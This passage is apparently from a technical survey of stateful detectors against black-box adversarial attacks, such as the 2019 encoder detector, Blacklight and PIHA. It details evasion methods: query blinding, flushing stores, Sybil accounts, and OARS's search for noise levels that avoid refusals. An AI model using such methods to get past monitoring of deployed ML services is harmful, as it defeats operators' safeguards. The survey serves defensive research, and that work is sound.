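Some attacks now finish before a detector that waits for 50 stored queries would make its first comparison. The 2026 label-only attack of Liu and colleagues would do so more than half the time, since it needed a median of 39 queries for an untargeted attack on an ImageNet network.

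### Query blinding

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also looked for ways around their own detector, and called the general method query blinding. The attacker wants the classifier's answer for an image x without sending x or anything close to it. A blinding function b turns x into one or more different-looking images, and a revealing function r works out the answer for x from the answers for those images:

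b(x) = {x′₁, …, x′ₙ}  and  f(x) ≈ r(f(x′₁), …, f(x′ₙ))

In the simplest version, b makes one randomly brightened or rotated copy, and r uses the copy's label as its estimate of the original's label. The attacker can also generate many candidates, compare them offline and discard those too close to one another.

A more elaborate version learns the blinding function. The attacker trains an auto-encoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs a version of it, here with some randomness r so that each run gives a different version α(x; r). The training loss is

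H(f(α(x; r)), f(x)) − min(‖α(x; r₁) − α(x; r₂)‖², 100)

The first term, a standard measure of disagreement between two predictions, penalises versions that the classifier labels differently from the original. The second rewards the network for making two versions of the same image differ, up to an ℓ2 distance of 10. Beyond that distance, the versions tended to lose their original label. The attacker can't train on the target, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner used a separate classifier trained on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 data.

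They tried these methods with both attacks, allowing up to 200,000 queries. They also counted how many detections a simpler detector, based on pixel distance, would have made in the NES runs:

| Attack and blinding | Success | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection | Detections by pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, mild brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 | 263 |
| NES, strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 | 51 | 60 |
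| NES, auto-encoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 | 12 |
| Boundary, brightness changes | 2% | 24,100 | 473 | 51 | not given |
| Boundary, auto-encoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 | not given |

The brightness changes did not lower the encoder's detection rate, which stayed at one flagged query in 51. NES needed fewer accounts than before only because it sent fewer queries, now estimating each score from 2 labels instead of 50. The Boundary Attack almost stopped working because it sets its step size from the answers to earlier queries, and the brightness changes distorted those answers.

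The encoder beat pixel distance against strong brightness changes, with 481 detections to 60. But this test favoured the encoder, which had been trained on the same kinds of alteration. The auto-encoder produced changes that the encoder had not trained on, and the detection rate fell from one query in 51 to one in 138. Chen, Carlini and Wagner still call their defense secure against query blinding, because an attacker who is detected 97 times loses 97 accounts.

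That figure depends on the attacker and the method, and it covers only successful attempts. If every failed attempt had used all 200,000 queries, the average would be roughly 550 accounts per success. However, the auto-encoder was never trained against an encoder, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest that training it to fool a substitute encoder might improve the attack.

Blinding is more effective when the service returns scores. The attacker picks a random direction u and sends two images, one at distance d from x and one slightly further away, at d + h. If the score changes at a steady rate along that line, its value at x is

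y₀ + (d/h)(y₀ − y₁)

where y₀ and y₁ are the two returned scores. With d = 2 and h = 0.1, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 give 0.50 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.30. The two images are close to each other, but every pair goes off in a new direction, so no query has 50 close neighbours. This let score-based NES succeed against the detector, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner leave services that return scores to future work. Rounding would help here. Scores rounded to two decimals could put the estimate wrong by about 0.2, because the formula multiplies their errors by 20.

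Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive a general limit on detectors of this type. They consider an attacker who adds random noise δ to an image, and an encoder that multiplies distances between images by something between K_L and K_U. The detection rate is then at most the probability that

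‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U / K_L) × M / (1 − false positive rate)

where M is the average distance between honest images. Larger noise therefore lowers the highest possible detection rate. The limit is too loose to help an operator choose a threshold, since raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% changes the right-hand side by less than 1%. Their measurements on two later detectors are more informative: for the same detection rate, larger noise forced the operator to accept more false positives.

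### How much a ban reveals

An attacker who had the encoder could design images to fool it, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner keep it secret. They also calculate how much an attacker could learn from bans. The service never returns a code or a distance, but a ban reveals that the last query was too similar to earlier ones.

In their best strategy, the attacker sends 50 queries and then continues with queries that each have a 1 in 18 chance of causing a ban. The ban comes after about 18 more on average, for a total of 68. What the attacker learns is which query caused it. For a chance p per query, the average information is

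[−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] / p

which is 5.6 bits at p = 1/18. Building a substitute model usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, so Chen, Carlini and Wagner expect that the attacker would need thousands of accounts.

The arithmetic is right, but an attacker can learn more than 5.6 bits per ban. Setting p = 1/18 maximises the information per query, whereas the defense is meant to make accounts the scarce resource. With p = 1/1,000, the attacker learns 11.4 bits per ban from about 1,050 queries, which would cost $1.58 at the $1.50 per thousand that Google charged. Doubling the queries adds only about one more bit, so it is hard to learn much more than this.

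Delaying bans puts a firm limit on how much an attacker can learn from each one. If the operator cancels accounts only at certain query counts, each 10% higher than the last, and no account sends more than about a million queries, then a ban can come at only about 104 points and reveals at most 6.7 bits. The delay also lets the attacker send up to 10% more queries before each ban.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the attacker needs to reconstruct the encoder. Often it would be enough to know how much noise makes two queries look unrelated. To test one noise level, the attacker sends a batch of noisy copies and sees whether the account survives. Ten such tests, each halving the remaining range, find the level to within a thousandth of the starting range and cost at most ten accounts. (OARS, the 2023 attack by Feng and colleagues, uses this kind of search.)

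In their own experiments, Chen, Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker the right noise level. The attacker used it to collect labels for 8,192 widely spread copies of an image, trained a substitute model on them and attacked that model. The detector flagged one query in 100, about half the usual rate, but the attack succeeded on only 14% of images, and only when it was untargeted.

### The $1,500 estimate

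Chen, Carlini and Wagner also estimate what an attack would cost someone who uses a single account and never gets caught. They assume the attacker knows in advance which queries would trigger a detection. If the store holds the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can send 10,000 unrelated images just before each detection to push the earlier attack queries out. The auto-encoder attack would need to do this 97 times, which takes 970,000 queries and costs about $1,500 at Google's price, compared with about $20 without the defense.

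If the store instead keeps each query for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait 97 times, which takes more than a year. Even a customer sending Google's maximum of 1,800 queries a minute would fill only 5.5 gigabytes in 100 hours, which costs $0.14 a month to store.

The estimate is low in one respect, because it assumes the attacker knows when a detection is coming. A more cautious attacker who cleared the store after every 50 queries would pay about $4,000. The restriction to one account matters much more. An attacker willing to lose 97 accounts would pay $20 for queries plus the price of the accounts. The total is less than $1,500 unless each account costs more than about $15, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner don't estimate what an account costs.

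### Two to 21 accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a rival detector, was the first paper to retest the 2019 design. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 design flagged less than 2% of attack queries, and 78% to 100% of attackers who continued after being detected succeeded within 100,000 queries. The design can flag at most one query in 51, so the 2% figure is not as bad as it sounds. But a detector that flags so few queries can do little unless each detection penalizes the attacker.

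Feng and colleagues measured the number of accounts in 2023. They begin with a test for per-account banning. The attacker sends the same image from one account until the operator bans the account, which takes about 50 queries, then sends that image from a second account. If the second account gets an answer, the operator probably keeps a separate store for each account, and the attacker can run an ordinary attack and switch accounts after each ban. The query from the second account also serves as the first query of the attack.

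The next table compares their results, which include the queries used by the test, with the 2019 results. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller set of directions, and SurFree searches randomly for a good direction without estimating a gradient.

| Attack | Year of test | Uses | Goal | Norm | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2019 | labels | targeted | ℓ∞ | 325,200 | 6,377 |
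| Boundary Attack | 2019 | labels | targeted | ℓ∞ | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES | 2023 | scores | targeted | ℓ∞ | 861 | 18 |
| HopSkipJump | 2023 | labels | targeted | ℓ2 | 1,063 | 21 |
| QEBA | 2023 | labels | targeted | ℓ2 | 948 | 19 |
| Boundary Attack | 2023 | labels | untargeted | ℓ2 | 680 | 14 |
| SurFree | 2023 | labels | untargeted | ℓ2 | 146 | 3 |
| Square Attack | 2023 | scores | untargeted | ℓ∞ | 67 | 2 |

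Square Attack succeeded on 98% of images and the other attacks on all of them. None of the 2023 attacks disguised its queries.

Better attacks are only one reason the number of accounts fell from thousands or hundreds to a few. NES used labels in 2019 and scores in 2023, so most of its improvement came from getting more informative answers. The Boundary Attack changed from targeted in 2019 to untargeted in 2023. The norm also changed to ℓ2, with a budget that limited the typical change per pixel value, which is easier to satisfy than an equal limit on the largest change.

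HopSkipJump is the closest comparison because it used labels and was targeted, like the 2019 attacks. It needed 21 accounts, against 288 for the unmodified Boundary Attack and 97 for the best blinded attack. Li and colleagues' figures support this count, since HopSkipJump needed a median of 957 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, or about 19 accounts. The looser norm probably explains some of the remaining difference.

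Most of Square Attack's 67 queries went to the test for banning. The attack itself took fewer than 20 on average, so an attacker who skipped the test would usually have finished on one account without being detected. The single-account cost estimate also falls, to roughly $300, because an attacker using HopSkipJump would have to clear a store of 10,000 queries about 20 times.

The operator could try to reduce the allowance by comparing each query with fewer neighbours. If the detector used 10 neighbours instead of 50 and still caught every account at the first opportunity, HopSkipJump would need about 92 accounts and SurFree about 9. But the operator would have to lower the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%, and Feng and colleagues conclude from the 2019 analysis that using fewer neighbours would produce far too many false positives.

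### The price of an account

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that per-account detectors assume an operator can link queries to identifiable people who hardly collaborate. Feng and colleagues reject that assumption, arguing that Sybil accounts (many accounts controlled by one attacker) cost so little that the detector "can be trivially broken".

Large networks of such accounts exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that used fraudulent accounts to resell access to its Claude language models to customers who wanted to train their own models on the answers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, according to a company statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). At 50 queries each, that many accounts could send a million similar images without triggering a detection, three times as many as the unmodified NES attack needed in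 2019.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which studies monitoring of individual language model users, points out that opening accounts takes time and payment details, and that switching between them can create patterns the operator notices. It recommends stricter identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to get. Such checks could make it hard for someone running HopSkipJump to get 21 accounts, but they would do little against an attack that succeeds within the first 50 queries.

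## Blacklight: one fingerprint store for all users

Blacklight (Li et al., final version 2022) compares each new query with the recent queries of all customers, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker. If the operator stored each account's queries separately, an attacker with 21 accounts would look like 21 unrelated customers.

Blacklight also responds differently to a match, refusing to answer the flagged query but leaving the account open. Li and colleagues argue that a ban is a harsh penalty for a false alarm and does little against someone with spare accounts. They also considered sending misleading answers, but these take more computation, and the operator would have to avoid giving a valid answer by accident.

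Refusing queries works only if the detector recognises nearly all of an attack's queries. The 2019 detector would be no use for this, because in an example from Li and colleagues it caught only six of 328.

Simply giving the 2019 detector a shared store would make it far too slow. With a million stored CIFAR-10 images, checking one query took 12 seconds, while classifying it took 50 milliseconds. Comparing an ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel took 23 minutes. Perceptual hashes, the short codes that websites use to find copies of known images, are fast, but they are designed to match heavily altered copies too. One of them, dhash, wrongly flagged over 10% of a set of Flickr photographs and 67% of a set of video frames. Li and colleagues needed a fast method that matches only nearly identical pictures.

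### How Blacklight makes a fingerprint

Blacklight first sorts the brightness values (0 to 255) into bins 50 levels wide. Values from 0 to 49 become 0, values from 50 to 99 become 1, and so on. This hides most small changes. It then joins the rows of the picture into one line and slides a window along it one value at a time. The window covers 20 values for CIFAR-10 and 50 for ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows.

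A cryptographic hash function turns the contents of each window into a large number, called a hash. Identical windows always give the same hash, but changing a single bin gives an unrelated one. Blacklight keeps the 50 largest hashes as the picture's fingerprint. If two pictures share most of their windows, they also share most of their largest hashes. Blacklight flags a new query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

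This example illustrates the procedure on a row of eight pixels with made-up hashes. The window covers three pixels, the fingerprint keeps three hashes, and two matches are enough to flag a query.

| Picture | Pixels | Bins | Hashes of the six windows | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 54, 130, 135, 210, 95, 40, 180 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3 | 41, 87, 15, 93, 62, 28 | 93, 87, 62 |
| B | 16, 50, 134, 131, 206, 91, 44, 176 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3 | 41, 87, 15, 93, 62, 28 | 93, 87, 62 |
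| C | 12, 46, 130, 135, 210, 95, 40, 180 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 1, 0, 3 | 36, 71, 15, 93, 62, 28 | 93, 71, 62 |

Picture B differs from A at every pixel, but each value stays in its bin, so the fingerprints are identical. In picture C, the second pixel drops from 54 to 46 and changes bins. That alters the two windows containing it, but C still shares 93 and 62 with A, so Blacklight flags it.

An attacker who knew where the bins begin and end could do better. Raising the third pixel of A from 130 to 150 and the sixth from 95 to 100 would change all six windows. Blacklight makes this harder by adding a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel value x before sorting it:

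bin = ⌊ ((x + salt) mod 255) / 50 ⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. If the salt for the second pixel is 10, then 54 becomes 64 and 46 becomes 56. Both fall in bin 1, so the change in picture C would no longer alter the fingerprint. Each pixel value has its own salt, which stays the same until the operator clears the store. The hash function also uses a secret salt, so an attacker can't compute fingerprints on their own computer.

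### How different two queries have to be

Li and colleagues calculate the chance that Blacklight flags a pair of pictures when D of their N windows differ. It is at most

Q⁺(D) = Σ C(N − D, k) · C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the chance that, of 50 windows drawn at random, more than 25 are unchanged. It is an upper limit because it assumes that both fingerprints draw from the same positions. In measurements on CIFAR-10, the real rate was close to the limit.

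To relate this to the size of a change, suppose the pixel values differ by d levels on average. The salts put each value at a random place in its bin, so about d/50 of the values change bins. A window of 20 values stays the same with a chance of about (1 − d/50)²⁰. Combining this with the formula gives rough figures for CIFAR-10:

| Average difference per pixel value | Windows unchanged | Chance of flagging the pair, at most |
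|---|---|---|
| 0.2 levels | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 1 level | 67% | 99% |
| 2 levels | 44% | 17% |
| 3 levels | 29% | under 0.1% |
| 5 levels | 12% | under one in a billion |

An NES probe with σ = 0.001 differs from its centre by about 0.2 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, so Blacklight should detect it almost every time. But Blacklight fails to match two queries that differ by 5 levels, and the usual perturbation budget of 0.05 allows about 13.

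The table covers a single pair, but Blacklight compares each query with the whole store. At 3 levels, a query that resembles a thousand earlier ones has a good chance of matching at least one of them. False alarms also become more likely as the store fills.

Noise is more likely to change a longer window. With the 50-value windows used for ImageNet, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves only about 13% of windows unchanged. This roughly fits Hooda and colleagues' finding that Blacklight struggled on ImageNet with noise above that level.

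### Storage and speed

Each fingerprint takes 1.6 kilobytes, so a million need about 2 gigabytes. Blacklight looks up each of a new query's 50 hashes in a table and counts how often each stored picture comes up. The lookup time stays about the same however many fingerprints the table holds. With a million fingerprints stored, a CIFAR-10 query took 4 to 8 milliseconds. Hashing took nearly all of that time, and a graphics processor reduced the total to 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet.

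Li and colleagues cite Facebook's moderation system as an example of a very large service. It handled about 300 million images a day, and storing a day's fingerprints would take 480 gigabytes, which is easily affordable.

### Results against standard attacks

Li and colleagues tested eight attacks on four classifiers, using 1,000 starting images for each combination (500 for ImageNet) and a random target label each time. An attack could send up to 100,000 queries. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. ECO is a score-based attack that doesn't estimate gradients, and Policy-Driven is a version of HopSkipJump with a network that learns which directions to try.

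| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average queries without Blacklight | Share of queries flagged | Queries answered before the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 100% | 12,621 | 98.3% | 2 |
| NES, labels | 89% | 67,126 | 98.7% | 2 |
| ECO | 89% | 16,887 | 99.4% | 2 |
| Boundary Attack | 95% | 6,082 | 64.4% | 25 |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 1,205 | 97.1% | 7 |
| QEBA | 99% | 1,009 | 96.9% | 6 |
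| SurFree | 100% | 1,396 | 96.8% | 8 |
| Policy-Driven | 100% | 1,198 | 97.3% | 7 |

When Blacklight refused the flagged queries, no attack succeeded on any of the four classifiers. The Boundary Attack got many more queries answered than the other attacks, apparently because it approaches the original image slowly, but it still failed after a million queries.

The same approach worked on text. Li and colleagues replaced each word of a film review with a list of numbers representing its meaning, and made fingerprints from the numbers. The defense stopped all three text attacks they tried and wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary queries.

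### Tests against adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues also tested attacks that try to make queries look less alike by adding noise to each CIFAR-10 query, or by shifting, rotating or zooming it slightly. Blacklight detected every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. However, an attack counted as detected if Blacklight flagged even one of its queries, and refusing one query wouldn't stop an attack. Feng and colleagues confirmed that attacks with such transformations had a 0% success rate against Blacklight.

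The noise test in Li and colleagues' earlier version, though, includes results for standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05 but none in between. The Boundary Attack succeeded 45% of the time at 0.01 and never at 0.05. At 0.01, two noisy copies of an image differ by about 3 levels per value, so Blacklight still catches some of them. At 0.02 they would differ by nearly 6, which should be enough to keep Blacklight from matching them. The test doesn't show whether the attack would still work at 0.02.

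A larger perturbation budget also helped the attacker. When the ℓ2 budget per pixel value was raised from 0.05 to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected only 40% of HopSkipJump attacks. Requiring 15 matching hashes instead of 25 didn't improve this figure, although it helped in several other cases. It also raised the false positive rate to 0.74%.

The attack designed most specifically for Blacklight first used refusals to work out the bin width and window length, then altered at least one pixel in every window. It succeeded up to 25% of the time without the salt on the pixels and never with it. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker the exact settings, it could evade detection by changing pixels by 50 levels, but such large changes made the answers useless for the search.

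To prepare for better attacks, Li and colleagues simulated a "perfect-gradient" attacker who learns the exact gradient from every query. They ran two white-box attacks and counted each step as one query. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack needed 6.3 queries on average, and Blacklight detected it every time. Projected gradient descent (PGD) needed only 3.1, and Blacklight detected 81% of the runs, while the rest finished without a match. Even a detected attacker might succeed by computing the adversarial example and submitting it after the store has been cleared.

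They also kept only a few evenly spaced queries from real attacks, to imitate attacks that need fewer queries. With 50 queries kept per run, Blacklight detected every run of four attacks and 89% of Boundary Attack runs. With 10, it detected 48% of Boundary Attack runs and 31% of label-only NES runs.

Blacklight's evaluation omits several adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues applied their countermeasures to only five of the eight attacks, leaving out QEBA, SurFree and Policy-Driven. They report no tests with Square Attack, or with the auto-encoder that had disguised queries best against the 2019 detector. They used refusals to discover Blacklight's settings, but not to find how much noise an ordinary attack needs to avoid a match. An attacker can repeat that test as often as necessary because there is no penalty for a refused query. Feng and colleagues built the OARS attack on this idea and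 raised success rates from near zero to almost 100%. Lee and colleagues evaded Blacklight in 2026 with a modified Boundary Attack.

Transfer attacks are a separate problem because they may not need similar queries. Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight with adversarial training, which stopped the one transfer attack they tried on CIFAR-10.

### The three-year estimate

An operator can't keep fingerprints forever, and Li and colleagues assume that the operator clears the store about once a day. An attacker can therefore stop after each refusal and continue after the next reset. The fastest attack to succeed this way, HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years.

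The attack took 1,121 queries, so the attacker got roughly one answer a day. An attack that needs fewer queries would take proportionally less time. At that rate, an untargeted attack on ImageNet would take about six weeks with the label-only attack of Liu and colleagues (a median of 39 queries) and less than two weeks with Square Attack (11).

The wait also applies to each picture separately, so someone who wants a thousand adversarial examples can work on a thousand pictures at the same time. The operator could clear the store once a month instead, which would slow these attacks by a factor of about 30. The extra storage would cost little, but legitimate pictures would be more likely to match a stored one by chance.

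### PIHA

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) keeps the shared store and the refusals but uses a perceptual hash as the fingerprint. As Hooda and colleagues describe it, PIHA slightly blurs the picture, keeps only the hue, and sums the hue values in blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. It then compares each block's sum with those of its neighbours and records which are higher. PIHA treats two pictures as similar if few of these comparisons differ.

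Noise tends to cancel out when PIHA adds up the 49 values in a block, which may be why it detected more noisy copies than Blacklight did on pictures 32 pixels wide. Both struggled on ImageNet once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.01. Because PIHA uses only hue, and grey has no hue, all black-and-white photographs would get the same fingerprint, so a service that analyses X-rays would need a different version.

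### Finding out what other customers have sent

With a shared store, one customer's queries affect the answers that other customers get. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues used this in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) to find out whether someone had already sent a particular picture. The attacker sends the same picture and checks whether the service refuses it.

A test of this attack on Blacklight used 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. First, 1,000 of them were sent as ordinary customers' queries, and then the attacker sent all 2,000. Blacklight refused every image it had seen before and none of the others, so the attacker could tell without error which images customers had sent. Storing hashes instead of pictures doesn't prevent this, because a refusal reveals that someone has already sent the image.

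The attacker needs ordinary access to the service but not the model's weights. Debenedetti and colleagues generally assume that the attacker also knows which filters the system uses and how they work, though some of their attacks don't require this. The attacker must already have the picture or a very close copy, and learns only that someone sent it since the last reset, not who. For example, someone with a copy of a patient's scan could check whether anyone had sent it to a diagnostic service that day. If only one clinic used the service, the attacker would also know who sent it.

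The attack is much less useful for searching through many pictures. Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.37% on ImageNet. At that rate, an attacker who tried 10,000 pictures would get about 37 false refusals. If only one of the pictures had come from another customer, the attacker couldn't tell which refusal was correct.

The attacker's query also goes into the store. A customer who sends the same picture later that day will get a refusal, so an attacker could deliberately block pictures by sending them first.

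Separate stores for each account would prevent all this, but they would bring back the problem of multiple accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but did not test, refusing a query only after a random number of similar ones. Suppose the operator picks a number from 1 to 10 for each picture and answers until it has that many similar queries in store. The attacker can send the picture repeatedly and count the answers. If nobody else has sent it, the count will be between 1 and 10. If one other customer has, it will be between 0 and 9. The attacker can be certain only if the count is 0 or 10, which has a one in ten chance of happening. But this defense also gives every attacker up to 10 answers about nearly identical pictures between resets, almost enough for a typical untargeted Square Attack.

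Debenedetti and colleagues point out that detectors of model copying would also leak in this way if they pooled all users' queries. So would services that store a language model's outputs so that people can check whether it wrote a given text.

### Refusing legitimate pictures

A shared store can also lead Blacklight to refuse harmless pictures that happen to look alike. Li and colleagues sent it a million random ImageNet pictures without clearing the store, and it refused 0.37% of them. At that rate, a service receiving 300 million images a day would refuse over a million a day. They also tested 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 search words. The average refusal rate was again 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail".

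Blacklight refused 1.74% of frames from YouTube videos of celebrities. Li and colleagues had first removed 33,227 exact copies of other frames, which Blacklight would also have refused, and including them raises the rate to about 7%. An operator could avoid refusing exact copies by returning the earlier answer, which would tell an attacker nothing new about the model.

A refusal is milder than a ban, but trying again doesn't help because the fingerprint still matches. The customer has to wait for the next reset.

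Blacklight would probably refuse a larger share of frames from surveillance cameras, the case Lee and colleagues raise, than from celebrity videos, where people and cameras move. When nothing moves in front of a fixed camera, consecutive frames differ mainly by sensor noise. If that noise changes each pixel value by one level on average, about two-thirds of the 20-value windows stay the same, and Blacklight would refuse nearly every frame after the first.

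## Using rejections to evade the detector: the 2023 OARS attack

Blacklight refuses queries that are too close to earlier ones, so an attacker learns from each refusal or answer whether a query was different enough. With enough of these replies, the attacker can work out how far apart queries have to be and keep them just that far apart.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker hardly needs the replies. Li and colleagues had tested NES at σ = 0.001, its usual noise level. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, simply tried larger values, accepting any wrong label at ε = 0.05. The table gives the share of pictures that a classifier behind Blacklight still labelled correctly:

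| Pictures | No attack | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 82.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.3% | 73.0% | 28.0% | 50.0% |

In the attacks that succeeded, Blacklight refused about 96% of queries at σ = 0.001 but under 3% at σ = 0.01. The ImageNet row also shows that too much noise hurts the attack, since large probes give a poorer estimate of the gradient. The best noise level is the smallest one that avoids refusals, which depends on the detector's settings. The final version of the paper introduces Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), an attack that searches for this level using the detector as its oracle.

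### Searching for the smallest noise level

OARS extends existing attacks such as NES. It first adapts the noise level by binary search. At each candidate level, the attacker sends a batch of noisy copies of the current picture and measures the share that is rejected. If that share is above a tolerated rate, the search moves to larger noise. Otherwise, it moves to smaller noise.

For NES on ImageNet, Feng and colleagues searched between σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5 in ten steps of 20 queries each, and tolerated a refusal rate of 5%, or one query in 20. With made-up refusal counts, the search might begin like this:

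| Step | σ tried | Refusals out of 20 | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2550 | 0 | 0.0100 to 0.2550 |
| 2 | 0.1325 | 0 | 0.0100 to 0.1325 |
| 3 | 0.0713 | 0 | 0.0100 to 0.0713 |
| 4 | 0.0406 | 4 | 0.0406 to 0.0713 |
| 5 | 0.0559 | 1 | 0.0406 to 0.0559 |
| 6 | 0.0483 | 2 | 0.0483 to 0.0559 |

Four more steps shrink the range to about 0.0005, and the attacker uses its upper end. The whole search takes 200 queries, which cost 30 cents at $1.50 per thousand.

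A batch of 20 queries gives only a rough estimate of the refusal rate. At a noise level where the detector refuses 10% of queries, a batch will contain at most one refusal 39% of the time, so the attacker may settle on slightly too little noise. OARS handles the remaining refusals by resampling, which means drawing new noise and trying again until it has enough answers or reaches a limit on attempts. If it reaches the limit first, it averages the answers it has. At a 5% refusal rate, 50 answers take about 53 queries.

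### Steps and boundary searches

The attack also has to avoid rejection when it moves to a new image. NES takes a small step after each gradient estimate, so the detector may reject the new image for being too close to the old one. OARS therefore runs a similar binary search for the smallest step that the detector accepts. If the detector still rejects a step, OARS tries other estimated directions.

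Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient, but each query is still nearly identical to an earlier one because the attack changes one square at a time. The OARS version changes several squares at once and searches for the smallest number that avoids rejection. It repeats the search whenever the attack shrinks the squares.

HopSkipJump has a further difficulty, because its search for the decision boundary halves the distance between queries each time. In the earlier example, the original image and the wrongly labelled one are 40 apart, and the boundary lies 0.30 of the way between them. The first four queries, at 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 of the way, are at least 2.5 apart. The fifth, at 0.28125, is only 1.25 from its nearest neighbours. If the detector rejects any query closer than 2 to an earlier one, the attacker has to stop at 0.3125, which is a distance of 0.5 past the boundary, whereas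 an unhindered search could have come within 0.00004.

OARS accepts the less precise position and searches for a stopping distance that doesn't trigger the detector. An attacker who starts further from the boundary also needs larger probes to estimate the next direction, because some must land on each side of the boundary.

### Results against Blacklight and other detectors

Feng and colleagues tested six attacks on 100 pictures per setting, using up to 100,000 queries per picture. The unmodified attacks, which stopped at the first refusal, never succeeded against Blacklight. The table shows the results for resampling alone and for the full method, with average queries per success in brackets.

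| Attack | Goal | CIFAR-10, resampling only | CIFAR-10, full OARS | ImageNet, resampling only | ImageNet, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | targeted | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 0% | 100% (10,551) |
| Square Attack | untargeted | 0% | 93% (218) | 0% | 84% (173) |
| HopSkipJump | targeted | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 0% | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | targeted | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 0% | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | untargeted | 79% (48) | 81% (145) | 71% (204) | 93% (1,006) |
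| Boundary Attack | untargeted | 7% (682) | 98% (3,302) | 28% (1,024) | 38% (4,262) |

A larger test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures gave similar success rates, from 83% to 99%. The ImageNet figures are less certain. *AdvQDet* (2024), which proposes a later detector, reran the attacks on ImageNet, and HopSkipJump with OARS succeeded 93% of the time against Blacklight. But this version of HopSkipJump needed only 1,909 queries on average without a defense, so it may have had an easier goal, such as causing any wrong label. The Boundary Attack did no better in the rerun, succeeding 37% of the time.

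Resampling alone didn't help the three attacks that estimate gradients, because at their usual settings almost every replacement query is also too close to an earlier one. It worked much better for SurFree, which searches at random and has many other directions to try. The 0% success rate reported earlier for rotated, shifted and zoomed queries does not apply to Square Attack, which succeeded on 33% of CIFAR-10 pictures, after two queries on average.

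The binary search was probably less important on CIFAR-10 than the comparison with resampling suggests. The search for the NES noise level started from a range of 0.05 to 0.5. Even at 0.05, a probe differs from its centre by about 10 brightness levels per value, and by the rough figures in the previous section, Blacklight stops matching pictures once they differ by about 5, so the search would have ended at the bottom of its range. Most of the improvement in NES may therefore come from using much larger noise, as in the first table. The search matters more when the attacker faces a stricter detector or doesn't know which one the operator uses.

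OARS also worked against PIHA, with success rates of 67% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and 46% to 100% on ImageNet. SurFree needed only resampling to beat PIHA on every ImageNet image. On a face-identification task with 307 people, NES succeeded every time against Blacklight and 97% of the time against PIHA. Three of the six attacks always succeeded against a detector built for malware classification, though with a larger perturbation budget of 0.2.

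*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports one NES attack with OARS on an ImageNet picture that succeeded after 3,075 queries, 97.4% of which got past Blacklight. On MNIST, QEBA succeeded 87% of the time against Blacklight but NES only 2%, even with the perturbation budget raised to 0.1.

In a preliminary test on text, Feng and colleagues used TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms. Blacklight cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on 100 texts. A version of OARS that inserted and removed words and spaces raised the success rate back to 78%, but it changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

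### The added cost

On CIFAR-10, a targeted NES attack needs about 900 queries against an undefended model and 1,540 with OARS against Blacklight. At $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the extra queries cost less than $1. The largest cost increase Feng and colleagues report is about $18, for a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet. Choosing the search ranges takes about 1,000 more queries, once for each new dataset.

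These figures cover only successful attacks, and HopSkipJump failed on half of the ImageNet pictures. If every failure had used all 100,000 queries, the attack would have averaged about 128,000 queries, or $190, per success. Blacklight might therefore be a real obstacle on ImageNet for an attacker who needs one particular picture misclassified and sees only labels. If the attacker could see scores, they could use NES, which never failed on ImageNet.

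Later attacks need less probing. Lee and colleagues point out that their modified Boundary Attack doesn't need the many queries OARS sends just to test the detector. The 2026 label-only attack by Liu and colleagues varies its patterns enough that Blacklight, with its recommended ImageNet settings, never detected it. In the same test, Blacklight detected at least 95% of the runs of each competing attack.

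### Attempts to repair Blacklight

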